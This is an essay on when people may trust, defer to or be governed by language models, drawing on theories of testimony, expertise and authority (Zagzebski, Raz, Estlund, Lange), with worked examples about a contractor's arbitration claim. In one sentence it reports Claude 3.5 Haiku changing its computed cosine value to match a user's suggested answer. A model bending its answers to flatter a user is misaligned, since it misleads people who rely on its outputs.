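You trust a thermometer because someone has calibrated it or because its past readings were right. Trust in a speaker usually also depends on the speaker's motives. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) discusses Elizabeth Fricker's account, which defines a trustworthy speaker as one who is sincere and competent on the subject. Other philosophers think you may believe a stranger who says the road is closed as long as you have no reason to doubt her, but you wouldn't trust a thermometer of unknown accuracy on the same terms.

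DuVall argues that language models are more like thermometers in this respect. A model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, he says, but its word alone doesn't justify a belief on any of the main theories of testimony, so the contractor needs to see the model's track record before believing its advice.

But a model's record is harder to interpret than an instrument's. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long it will take. Its owner soon learns to add ten minutes or so. A chatbot's reliability varies with the question, and its users often don't find out whether an answer was right. A thermometer that was accurate yesterday is probably accurate today, but a model that added up the invoices correctly may still misjudge whether the owner waived the requirement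 for written orders. Mentioning the temperature you expect also doesn't change a thermometer's reading, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku adjusted its value for the cosine to fit the user's answer.

Like a human speaker, a model takes follow-up questions, fits its answer to the person asking and can be biased. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists the differences. Models probably have no beliefs or intentions, they can't be sincere, they lose nothing if they are wrong, and it makes no sense to resent them. Bell recommends treating a model as if it were a human speaker when a question depends on features they share, such as a track record, and dropping the comparison when the question depends on one of the differences.

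This seems sensible for the contractor's question. He cares about an adviser's sincerity mainly because insincere advisers mislead people, and a record of accurate forecasts would address that worry directly. He would still have reason to ask who built the model and whether the builder profits when people drop their claims.

### Experts and authorities

In 2001, Alvin Goldman defined an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and who can use this knowledge to answer new questions. Expertise in this sense depends on how someone compares with a whole community, whereas epistemic authority depends on how they compare with one person. A second-year law student isn't an expert on building contracts, but she may know enough to be an authority for the contractor. The retired judge who reviews his file is an expert, but she isn't an authority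 for an arbitrator who knows as much as she does.

Linda Zagzebski holds that you should treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, prefers Christoph Jäger's definition. His definition requires you to correctly believe that the authority is in a substantially better position than you on the subject, is therefore able to help you reach some goal, and is prepared to do so. The goal might be a true belief or something else, such as understanding.

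Goldman's and Zagzebski's definitions refer to an expert's or authority's beliefs, so a system without beliefs fails them however accurate it is. Functional accounts define authority only by what a source does for the people who rely on it. Rico Hauswald defends one in "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025). According to Bell, Hauswald starts from the way people defer, which already includes deferring to sources that have no beliefs or don't testify. He therefore redefines an epistemic authority as anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that you should adopt the attitude it points to. On this definition, some AI systems are authorities in the same sense as people.

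Bell objects that the account reduces authority to reliability, since tree rings would also qualify as authorities by indicating a tree's age strongly enough to settle the matter. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise at all, however accurate their predictions. Lange, by contrast, finds it so plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities that he counts this against any account that requires an authority to have beliefs. His argument gives critics who don't share that intuition no reason to agree.

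Jäger's definition excludes the tree rings because a tree isn't prepared to help anyone. Whether a model is prepared to help depends on whether being prepared requires an intention or only a readiness to answer. The contractor can decide whether to believe the forecast without settling this question. The label would matter more if it entitled a source to special treatment beyond what its accuracy justifies.

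### Should the model's view replace yours?

Zagzebski adapts Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority to belief. She thinks an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, which philosophers call preemption. The main argument for preemption is that if a source has a better track record than you do, you will do best by adopting its answer every time, because any compromise with your own opinion will only bring in your mistakes.

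The argument is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose that a model correctly forecasts 90% of building claims and the contractor's lawyer 70%. Half of such claims succeed, both forecasters are equally good at spotting winners and losers, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 claims, the results would on average be:

| | Lawyer right | Lawyer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 63 | 27 |
| Model wrong | 7 | 3 |

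The lawyer and the model agree on 66 claims and are right on 63 of them, so a shared answer is right with probability 63/66, or about 0.95. They disagree on the other 34. The model is right on 27 of these, a probability of 27/34, or about 0.79. A lawyer who weighs both opinions properly will therefore side with the model every time they disagree, and she will be right on 90 claims, the same as if she had ignored her own opinion. If she sided with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she would be right on only 80.

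So preemption gives the best yes-or-no answer here, but weighing gives a better idea of how far to trust it. That difference can change what the contractor should do. Suppose it costs $5,000 to bring his $40,000 claim and the model predicts a loss. If the lawyer agrees, he has about a 4.5% chance of winning, which makes the claim worth about $1,800 on average. If she disagrees, his chance is about 21% and the claim is worth about $8,200, which makes it a reasonable gamble. Someone who discarded the lawyer's opinion would put the chance at 10% in both cases, value the claim at $4,000 and not bring it.

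The result also depends on whether the lawyer's errors are independent of the model's. If she were wrong about every claim the model got wrong, and about 20 others, she and the model would agree on 80 claims and be right about 70 of them. That is 87.5%, which is lower than the model's overall accuracy. Her agreement would be a slight warning sign, because all of the model's errors would be among the claims they agreed on. And if she forms her opinion by reading the model's analysis, her agreement may be no evidence at all.

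Weighing the model's forecast against other evidence can reverse the conclusion if the contractor has information that the model lacks. Suppose he has an email in which the owner waived the requirement for written orders, but forgot to put it in the file. The model's forecast gives odds of 9 to 1 against him. If such an email is 20 times as likely to turn up in a winning claim as in a losing one, the odds become 20 to 9 in his favor, a 69% chance of winning. The conclusion can also change if the lawyer knows that she is better at some kinds of cases than her average suggests. If she is right about 95% of waiver disputes and the model is right about 90%, she should trust her own judgment when they disagree about one.

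### Lange's alternative

Lange accepts that preemption is attractive for AI systems, which don't get tired and can be very accurate in a narrow field. He argues against it with three objections that philosophers have raised about human authorities and that he considers more serious for machines.

An authority may not have considered your reasons. People tend to notice when a human expert has overlooked something, but an opaque system with an impressive record can look infallible, so users may assume it has already accounted for their evidence. The contractor might never mention the email because he assumes the model has allowed for such things.

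Lackey has also argued that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities. If you replace your own reasons with those of a bad authority, you lose what you would need to notice that it is bad. Lange thinks algorithms make this trap harder to escape, because they also influence what people read, and because AI systems don't display the hesitation or incoherence that reveals a bad human expert. Language models display more of these signs than the medical imaging systems he often has in mind. A model shows signs of unreliability when it contradicts its own example or changes its answer after someone reorders the options, a weakness Lange mentions, but a user who asks each question once won't see them.

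The third objection is that someone who preempts gives up their own reasons for a belief and may get none in return. A doctor who adopts a scanner's diagnosis and sets her own reasoning aside no longer has any medical reason for what she believes. A language model does supply reasons, so the contractor would have some to replace his own, but he would still have to check that they were good.

Lange proposes that people treat an AI authority's output as a weighty reason to combine with their own, which philosophers call a total-evidence view. He turns this into a rule under which users defer by default and hold back in four situations:

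1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, as when a model tested on building disputes forecasts a patent case.
2. Evidence shows that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors, such as favoring whichever side has the more confident lawyer.
3. A person or system of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered, such as the missing email.

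In the fourth situation, Lange suggests either giving the system the new information and asking again or weighing it against the system's conclusion.

In the example with 100 claims, none of the four conditions applies. The lawyer's 70% isn't comparable to the model's 90%, and she has no evidence that the model lacks. Under Lange's rule, she therefore defers every time, as she would under preemption. The rule allows only deferring or holding back, so her disagreement doesn't affect what she does, even though it doubles the contractor's chance of winning. The practical difference from preemption is that she has to keep her own reasons in mind to tell whether a condition applies. Lange thinks this would slow the loss of professional skill and that it gives people a reason, independent of accountability, to oversee AI systems.

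His third condition is difficult to apply when two models disagree. Goldman suggested that a layperson choosing between rival experts should look at their track records, their interests and how many other experts agree with them. He also warned that this agreement counts for little if the others are only repeating a leader. Four models may agree with each other and not with a fifth because they were trained on much of the same text. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a more general tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing it on its authority. Track records ease this tension, because the contractor can count correct forecasts without knowing how to make one.

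Lange concludes that few current AI systems meet the requirements for deference. Narrow systems come closest, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. A high score on legal research questions wouldn't be enough for the contractor to defer to a model, because it doesn't measure how often the model correctly predicts awards in disputes like his.

### What deference can't pass on

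If the forecast deserves belief, the contractor can learn from it that he would lose, but he won't understand why from the forecast alone. He couldn't tell whether a text message would have counted as a written order, or write a better clause into his next contract. He doesn't need to understand why if he is only deciding whether to spend $5,000, but his lawyer does if she has to argue the case.

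Alison Hills argues in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) that the loss is most serious in ethics. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she believes a reliable friend who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but Eleanor can't explain why it is wrong or work out what follows for wearing leather. If she stops eating meat, she won't be acting on the reasons that make it wrong.

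Suppose instead that the contractor has a signed change order and a strong legal claim, and asks a model whether it would be wrong to pursue it against a retired teacher who spent her savings on the building. The model answers that it would, and he drops the claim. Even if this is the right thing to do, he can only tell employees who ask why he gave up the money for their wages that a model advised it.

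One can object that moral understanding isn't always worth the risk of getting the answer wrong. The contractor has $40,000 at stake and may know that this distorts his judgment. Paulina Sliwa has defended moral testimony partly by arguing that people often ask for moral advice for reasons like this, and that there seems to be nothing wrong with doing so. Hills's claim still holds in a more limited form, since deferring may be the best he can do on a particular occasion but doesn't make him better at judging the next case.

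An adviser can also give him reasons instead of only a verdict. If one of the model's reasons is that the teacher ordered the work knowing its price, and he sees for himself why that matters, he is no longer deferring to the model. It then doesn't matter whether the model understood what it wrote, just as he can learn from a textbook that understands nothing.

Where he does defer, he needs a track record, and morality doesn't supply one as arbitration does, because hard moral questions have no agreed answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports models' answers to the trolley problem, which asks whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o was asked 1,000 times and answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%. Most of its other replies avoided a clear answer. If only one of the two answers is right, GPT-4o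 gave it less than half the time. OpenAI's o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time, but this consistency doesn't show that yes is correct.

Training a system on an expert's judgments still leaves the question of whether to believe the expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would advise.

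### How people rate a model's moral advice

Researchers can't check moral advice against an answer key, so they have asked people to rate it. In the best-known comparison, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier part of the research, people slightly preferred the model's moral explanations to those written by members of the public.

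Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer Appiah thought about long and seriously. He thinks it wrongheaded to treat the average verdict of such raters as more reliable than Appiah's. Writing style could also influence raters. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing the source and preferred GPT-4's to those written by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human writers were undergraduates and attributes the preference to style.

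Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) partly addressed both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that the styles would match, and their raters included a small panel of experts (academics and clergy) as well as business students and members of the public. Raters who saw one piece of advice at a time found the model's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who compared them side by side chose the model's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

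The researchers then divided 642 people into three groups to see how knowing the source affects people's preferences. People who saw only the dilemma preferred to receive advice from an AI in 27.4% of cases. People who read both pieces of advice chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases when the sources were labeled and in 53.7% when they were not. The increase from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret, because the first group said whose advice they would like to receive and the others said which advice was more useful. The two groups that read the advice answered the same question about the same text, so the labels alone lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

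Meincke and colleagues conclude that the debate should move from whether AI can give expert ethical advice to whether people will trust it. That is premature, because their evidence that the advice is expert is that people found it useful. Those judgments would be good evidence if people could reliably recognize good moral advice, but people who could do that would have less need of an adviser. The results are better evidence that people who don't know the source find a model's moral advice about as convincing as a distinguished philosopher's, which would be worth knowing even if the advice were bad.

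### How displayed reasoning invites deference

Many models now show users a version of their chain of thought before the answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this encourages people to defer for the wrong reasons. When a screen displays labels such as "analysing" or "evaluating", or text in which the model appears to reconsider an assumption, users find it natural to think of the system as a mind at work. That alone doesn't make them defer, because there are many minds they wouldn't trust to calculate a dose of medicine. But it makes the system seem like something they could defer to, and its reputation for superior intelligence then persuades them to do so. Users may also assume that a system that does one task well is competent at others.

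The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment. Lack and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted a system more because it offered an explanation, even though the explanation was random and unrelated to the output. They also cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. That figure is weaker evidence, because people may skip the link when nothing important depends on the answer.

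Their worry applies to the lawyer with the 70% record. Her opinion was useful because her mistakes were independent of the model's. If she watches the model appear to weigh the contract, the invoices and the owner's request before she forms her own view, she is likely to overlook the same things it did. She may then agree with it, and the contractor will treat a 90% forecast as a 95% one.

Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons, and they want training in the use of AI to warn against it. This would protect users who treat an explanation as proof of competence, but it would also take away something that the contractor and his lawyer can check against what they know. If the model predicts defeat partly because the owner never waived the requirement for written orders, and the contractor remembers her email, he can see what the model missed,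 which he couldn't do from the prediction alone.

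## What gives anyone the right to decide

Suppose the contractor has filed his claim and the owner sends him a forecast from a model that correctly predicts the outcome of 90% of building disputes. The model predicts that the contractor will lose, and the owner writes that this settles the matter. The owner is wrong, because the model's accuracy makes its forecast worth believing but doesn't entitle it to decide the dispute. The contractor may have good reason to believe the forecast and even to drop the claim, but he has no duty to do so.

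Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that people have a right to rule because they know best. His answer to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know far better than her patient which operation he needs, and he would be foolish to ignore her, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. He denies only that this ability gives them authority.

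The economist Bryan Caplan, debating Estlund over how much power economists should have over policy, was unconvinced. He replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund grants in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and that his question sometimes has a good answer. He thinks the answer has to be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Racist views, for example, don't qualify, but some reasonable, mistaken views do. Otherwise, whoever knew the true religion could use that knowledge to justify ruling everyone else. Similarly, a company's accuracy figures for its model might be correct, but the contractor could reasonably distrust tests that the company chose.

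Critics doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) therefore looks for a limit on rule by experts that doesn't require such a line. He starts from a theory that gives expertise a much larger role than Estlund does.

### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn their position by helping the people they direct do what those people already have reason to do. Zagzebski adapted this theory for belief. Placani (2021) sets out its parts in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

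Under the normal justification thesis, someone has legitimate authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The contractor and the owner both have reason to see that the owner pays what the contract requires and no more. Suppose half of disputed bills are valid, and owners never pay them voluntarily. Without an arbitrator, the money ends up with the right person half the time. If both sides obey an arbitrator who is right in 80% of cases, that rises to 80%.

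Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An arbitrator should therefore consider the clause on change orders, the owner's request and any waiver, and ignore whether the owner might hire her again. Raz presents this as a standard for authorities and doesn't claim that they always meet it.

According to the preemption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons that the authority was supposed to weigh. The contractor can still believe that the owner owes him $40,000, but after the award he can't treat this as a reason to take her property. If both sides weighed the award against their own opinions of the case, it wouldn't settle their dispute. Preemption has limits, though. *The Service Conception* notes Raz's clarification that a directive doesn't exclude reasons for doing what it requires. A directive also has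 no force outside its subject, so the contractor may refuse to work for this owner again.

Finally, the independence condition limits authority to matters where doing the right thing is more important than deciding for yourself. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by letting the board decide. Deciding for yourself matters more when choosing whom to marry, even if a matchmaker would choose better. Perhaps the contractor should also decide for himself whether to pursue a retired teacher for her savings, but the same isn't true of how much she owes under the contract.

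### Authority without understanding

The normal justification thesis does not mention understanding. Viehoff defines an expert as someone who judges a subject more reliably than you do, and he leaves open whether this comes with deeper understanding. In his example, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who can't perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger what to do. She should do it because he says so. People already obey machines in similar situations. An automated defibrillator analyzes the patient's heart rhythm and tells bystanders when to stand clear. It would be a serious mistake for a bystander to refuse to follow it before learning whether it understood cardiology.

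Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's service conception of authority to official decisions. If reliability is all that matters, a sufficiently accurate model could have authority over a citizen even though it understood nothing and nobody had appointed it. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) describes a common criticism of the service conception, that it justifies too much, and this case looks like an example.

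Raz's dependence thesis might exclude such a model. A model that rejected a claim whenever the contractor's file was thin might be right 90% of the time, since people with good claims tend to keep good records, but it wouldn't be basing its awards on the contract. A model comes much closer to meeting the standard if its result changes when someone adds an email waiving the clause, but stays the same when someone makes the lawyer's letter more confident. So the thesis seems to require a decision-maker that responds to reasons. This is close to the abilities that Hills counts as understanding, and it doesn't obviously require consciousness. But because the thesis describes how authorities should act, someone could still say that the model that looks only at the file's thickness has authority and exercises it badly.

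Raz's requirement that a directive express somebody's view may be another obstacle. Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), the blog of the legal philosopher John Danaher, explains it with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide their land. If the arbitrator tells them to divide it fairly, he only hands back the question they couldn't answer. To help them, he has to judge what fairness requires and tell them, for example, to put the boundary halfway between the fences. Raz therefore holds that a directive must present an agent's view of what the farmers should do, and that they must be able to identify what it requires without reopening the question of what is fair.

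The parties must be able to tell what an award requires of them, and a model's award meets this condition because "the claim is denied" is clear. It is less clear whose view the award expresses. The model may not have a view if a new session with the same file might decide the other way. But Raz doesn't require the view to belong to a single person, and a group's view may differ from its members' views. Suppose three arbitrators vote separately on whether the owner asked for the work, whether she waived the clause and whether the price was reasonable, and each votes against the contractor on a different point. The contractor wins every vote two to one, even though each arbitrator thinks he should lose the case.

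The association that adopted the model thinks the model's awards should count, but it has no view on whether this contractor is owed $40,000, so the award doesn't express the association's view on that question. Leiter Reports' *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (2010) makes a similar argument about legal systems that treat moral principles as law. A student, Lisa Christensen Gee, pointed out that this practice expresses the officials' view about what should count as law. The post replies that a particular principle could still be valid law without expressing anyone's view about what people should do.

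On Raz's account, a human who reads the draft and adopts its conclusion supplies a view, which the model may lack. But Raz requires only that a directive be presented as someone's view, because he is describing what it takes to claim authority at all. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would meet that requirement.

### Finding the better judge

Viehoff's limit on expertise is that following an expert helps the people who are supposed to obey only if they are better at recognizing the expert than at answering the original question. Suppose the contractor's own judgment about building disputes is right 70% of the time. He can obey one of two models, which are right 90% and 40% of the time, but he identifies the better one only 60% of the time. If he obeys the one he picks, he will be right in 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% of cases, which is no better than his own judgment.

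You can recognize a good shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because you can tell whether the shoes fit. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is different, since the only way to check someone's moral record is to use your own moral judgment. People with different values will therefore recognize different experts, so no single expert will have authority over all of them. An award falls in between, because it is easy to check whether a written order exists, but whether the owner's behavior made it unfair to rely on the clause is partly a moral question.

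The 90% record also measures how well the model predicts arbitrators. If the model replaced them, there would be no new human awards to compare it with, and its old record would be evidence that it was right only to the extent that the arbitrators were right.

Even if we could measure reliability perfectly, two models could both be more reliable than the parties and still disagree about who should get the money. Each would satisfy the normal justification thesis, so something else has to determine whose award counts. *The Role of Authority* makes the general objection that being able to play an authority's role isn't enough to have authority.

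Viehoff distinguishes between obeying experts and appointing them. An arbitrator's expertise can be just a reason to appoint her, while her power comes from her office, whose authority rests on something other than her expertise. If the association that appoints arbitrators mistakenly chooses a worse candidate, the parties still have to obey that candidate. A model's accuracy could similarly be a reason to appoint it, provided the office has authority and a model can hold that office. Theories of legitimacy differ about where the office's authority comes from.

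### Consent

Arbitration rests on the parties' agreement, which by itself requires almost nothing of the decision-maker. The contractor and the owner could agree to toss a coin for the $40,000, and the loser would have to accept the result even though a coin understands nothing. They could also agree to accept a model's decision. The decision-maker has to understand the dispute only if the parties agreed to a process that involves understanding. If their contract calls for a decision by an experienced arbitrator, they haven't agreed to have a model decide and an arbitrator sign.

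Showing that people have agreed at all is often harder. Suppose a building platform changes its terms to let its model settle all disputes, and treats continued use of the site as acceptance. Estlund argues that you can't consent to something without realizing it, because the point of consent is to let you choose whether to be under an authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) discusses A. John Simmons's conditions for treating silence as agreement. Everyone must understand what silence means, and objecting must be easy and must not harm the objector too much.

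It is disputed whether consent requires an acceptable alternative. David Hume compared citizens who stay in their country to a man carried onto a ship against his will, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea. But people also buy health insurance because the alternative is terrible, and they still owe the premiums. A contractor who can't find work without the platform may therefore have consented, if he knew about the term.

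Consent does less to justify official decisions. Most people have never agreed to their government's authority, and nobody asks them before a tax office starts using a model.

### A fair hearing

Estlund argues that to bind people who never agreed to it, a procedure must be fair and also have some tendency to reach good decisions. He asks why, if fairness were enough, countries don't replace elections with a coin toss, which everyone would be equally unable to influence. His model is a jury trial. A jailer must not release a convicted prisoner whom he privately believes to be innocent, because the verdict binds him even if it is wrong. The verdict has this force partly because evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation make trials better than chance at identifying the guilty.

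Estlund thinks a democracy's laws can bind people even if a panel of experts would have made better ones. On his view, a fair procedure must do better than chance to have authority, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one available. A model therefore can't displace a fair human procedure just by being more accurate.

A hearing also requires that the parties' arguments can affect the result for the right reasons. If the contractor argues that the owner waived the clause, the decision-maker must be able to recognize what a waiver is and why it matters. Understanding, meaning the ability to handle such arguments reliably, is therefore at least very helpful and probably necessary. An association could test for it by running the model on the file with the argument, without it, and with a bad argument in its place. If nothing the contractor writes ever changes the outcome, he has not had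 a real hearing.

Besides a chance to change the outcome, some people want a hearing to let them tell their story to someone who can appreciate what losing would mean to them. If a fair procedure requires this, a model without experience can't conduct one, however well it handles arguments. But the arbitrator in the contractor's case decides on written statements and never meets him. Anyone who considers this procedure fair already accepts that a party can have a hearing without that kind of personal contact.

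### Reasons the public can check

In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and constrain how decisions are made. He adapts Estlund's worry about rule by those who know best. If decisions are legitimate only when people can take part in making them and understand how they are made, then a system that nobody can follow threatens legitimacy even if it produces better results. Some of this problem comes from secrecy, which a government could fix by publishing more. Opacity is harder to fix, because publishing a network's billions of connection strengths would explain very little to anyone.

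Few citizens understand tax law, but a lawyer can explain it to one who asks. Other judges can reconstruct and criticize a judgment even though nobody can inspect the brain of the judge who made it. People can do much the same for a model's award when they can check its reasons against the file, so Danaher's worry is strongest in close cases.

In "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024), Seth Lazar argues that authority requires explanation. In his view, power over other people raises questions about what it is for, who holds it and how they use it, and good aims answer only the first. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell that the right people are exercising the power in the right way, so those who use computational systems have to be able to explain them. They owe that explanation to the whole political community, not only to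 the person a decision went against.

This matters more as one system decides more cases. An arbitrator who is slightly too strict about waivers harms a few contractors, but the same strictness in a model that decides 10,000 disputes a year amounts to a policy, and no contractor can detect it from his own award. Lazar's argument fits private arbitration poorly, since parties often choose arbitration to keep their dispute confidential. It applies much more clearly to tax audits and social benefits, where officials already use automated systems.

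Both philosophers hold that the public's understanding matters most. A decision-maker that understands nothing, such as a published formula for calculating a pension, can be legitimate as long as the people responsible can explain why the formula is good and show that they applied it. A model that understood contracts brilliantly would still not be legitimate if nobody could explain it.

### Equal standing

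Another objection to being ruled by the wise is that it makes everyone else their inferiors. Many democrats think that laws bind people partly because each citizen had an equal say in making them. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's normal justification thesis therefore fails to capture when a democratic government is legitimate. Even if a wise dictator helped people act on their reasons better than a parliament does, citizens could still object that they had no equal say.

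Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson apply a related idea to courts in "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to be judged themselves. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day face the same charge before other jurors, but a model could not. Understanding and skill don't matter to this argument, which would rule out even an excellent machine but not a foolish citizen.

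This argument is weak where roles don't reverse in practice, which is often. A judge with a secure salary will probably never face eviction, and an arbitrator from abroad may never be subject to the law she applies. Defenders of the argument can say that being formally subject to the same rules is enough, but then they have to explain why a formality matters so much. The argument also seems to suit prison sentences, where a community condemns one of its members, better than a dispute over a bill.

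### Models in democratic deliberation

If democratic decisions get their legitimacy from equal standing, it matters whether models can contribute to the discussions in which citizens reach those decisions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 runs in which five model agents considered one of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents deliberated in two-thirds of the runs and only answered a survey twice in the rest. The runs used 11 setups, with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

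Since these topics have no agreed answers, Flechtner uses a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a set of considerations, such as the importance of protecting a historic bridge, and rank some policies. For each pair of participants i and j, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations agree, ρ(C_i, C_j), and how closely their rankings of the policies agree, ρ(P_i, P_j). The index is

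DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ(C_i, C_j) − ρ(P_i, P_j)| over all pairs

The index equals 1 if every pair of people agree on policies to the same extent that they agree on considerations, so consistent disagreement scores as high as consensus. If a pair agree on considerations at 0.8 but on policies at only 0.3, their score is 1 − 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.

| Measure | People | Groups of models |
|---|---|---|
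| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the index after deliberation | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Difference between members' answers at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that difference | −1.21 | +0.26 |

The models were as respectful as people and justified their positions about as well, but their deliberation improved the index less than a third as much. They did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, and their scores fell on ethically contested ones, such as begging in Uppsala. Groups of five copies of one model began with about a third of the diversity of opinion in human groups, and even groups that mixed models from different companies had only about half.

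In a small pilot of 60 deliberations, Flechtner gave the agents value profiles based on real participants' answers. The agents' opinions then differed more than people's did, but the index still didn't improve. People in assemblies converged mainly in their policy preferences, while these agents converged in their considerations and their preferences stayed about the same.

Flechtner concludes that models can support human deliberation but that the evidence doesn't justify treating them as deliberators. He applies this to the "Habermas Machine", a system that writes statements intended to express a group's common ground. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, but he points out that people can approve a statement without reasoning their way to it together. This is less of a problem if the statement is only a draft and the participants then argue over it and vote.

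Better scores on the index wouldn't entitle a model to a vote. Citizens don't have to prove they deliberate well before taking part, and many would fail if they had to. They have a right to take part because the decisions will govern them and they are one another's equals. The experiments are evidence about whether a model's contribution is useful, but not about whether anyone owes the model a place in the discussion.

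### When a rule should bend

Deciding well sometimes means departing from a rule. Aristotle described equity as a correction of the law where its general wording fails in a case the lawmaker didn't foresee. An arbitrator might excuse a missing signature, for example, if the owner had agreed to the exact price by email. To do this well, the arbitrator has to understand the purpose of the clause requiring a signature. A reliable record on ordinary cases is little evidence of such understanding, because cases that call for equity are by definition unusual.

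In "Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice" (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict that AI adjudication will encourage what they call codified justice, which favors standard rules over discretion. They warn that even if the machines make no mistakes, people may come to value what machines do well, such as consistency, and stop expecting judges to consider whether a rule suits the case. Posner and Saran's experiments, in which models followed the law more strictly than judges did, fit this prediction.

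Mercy, unlike equity, gives an offender less punishment than he deserves. A merciful judge might agree that an offender deserves two years in prison but give him one because his mother is dying. Someone might object that only a being capable of compassion can show mercy. The offender gets the same year of freedom whatever the judge feels, so this objection depends on mercy having a value beyond the shorter sentence. Perhaps mercy matters because someone with the right to punish him chooses not to exercise it fully. That right belongs to the state, which could in principle instruct a model to shorten sentences in such cases. But the offender could then claim the reduction under a rule, and it would no longer be clear that anyone had shown him mercy.

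An arbitrator has much less room for mercy than a criminal judge. If an arbitrator excuses the retired teacher from a valid debt out of pity, the contractor loses that money. Many arbitration rules let an arbitrator decide based on fairness instead of law only if both parties have expressly authorized it. Without that authorization, the job doesn't require the ability to show mercy, so a model's lack of it isn't a reason to prefer a human.

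### The human alternative

Human judges often fall short of the ideal that people compare machines to. In "Refugee Roulette" (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88%. Differences between the applicants can't easily explain a gap that large.

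A more famous finding has weaker evidence behind it. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards approved about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Critics replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, since prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last before a break. So the pattern may have had little to do with hunger.

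Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, discusses Zoe McCallum's argument that things like the time of day don't affect AI's judgments. He agrees that people are far more biased than machines, but he thinks being judged by a machine still feels wrong because people sense countless differences between cases without being able to name them. This may be true of good judges, but a judge who responds to features she can't name may also be responding to the defendant's accent, and neither she nor the defendant can check.

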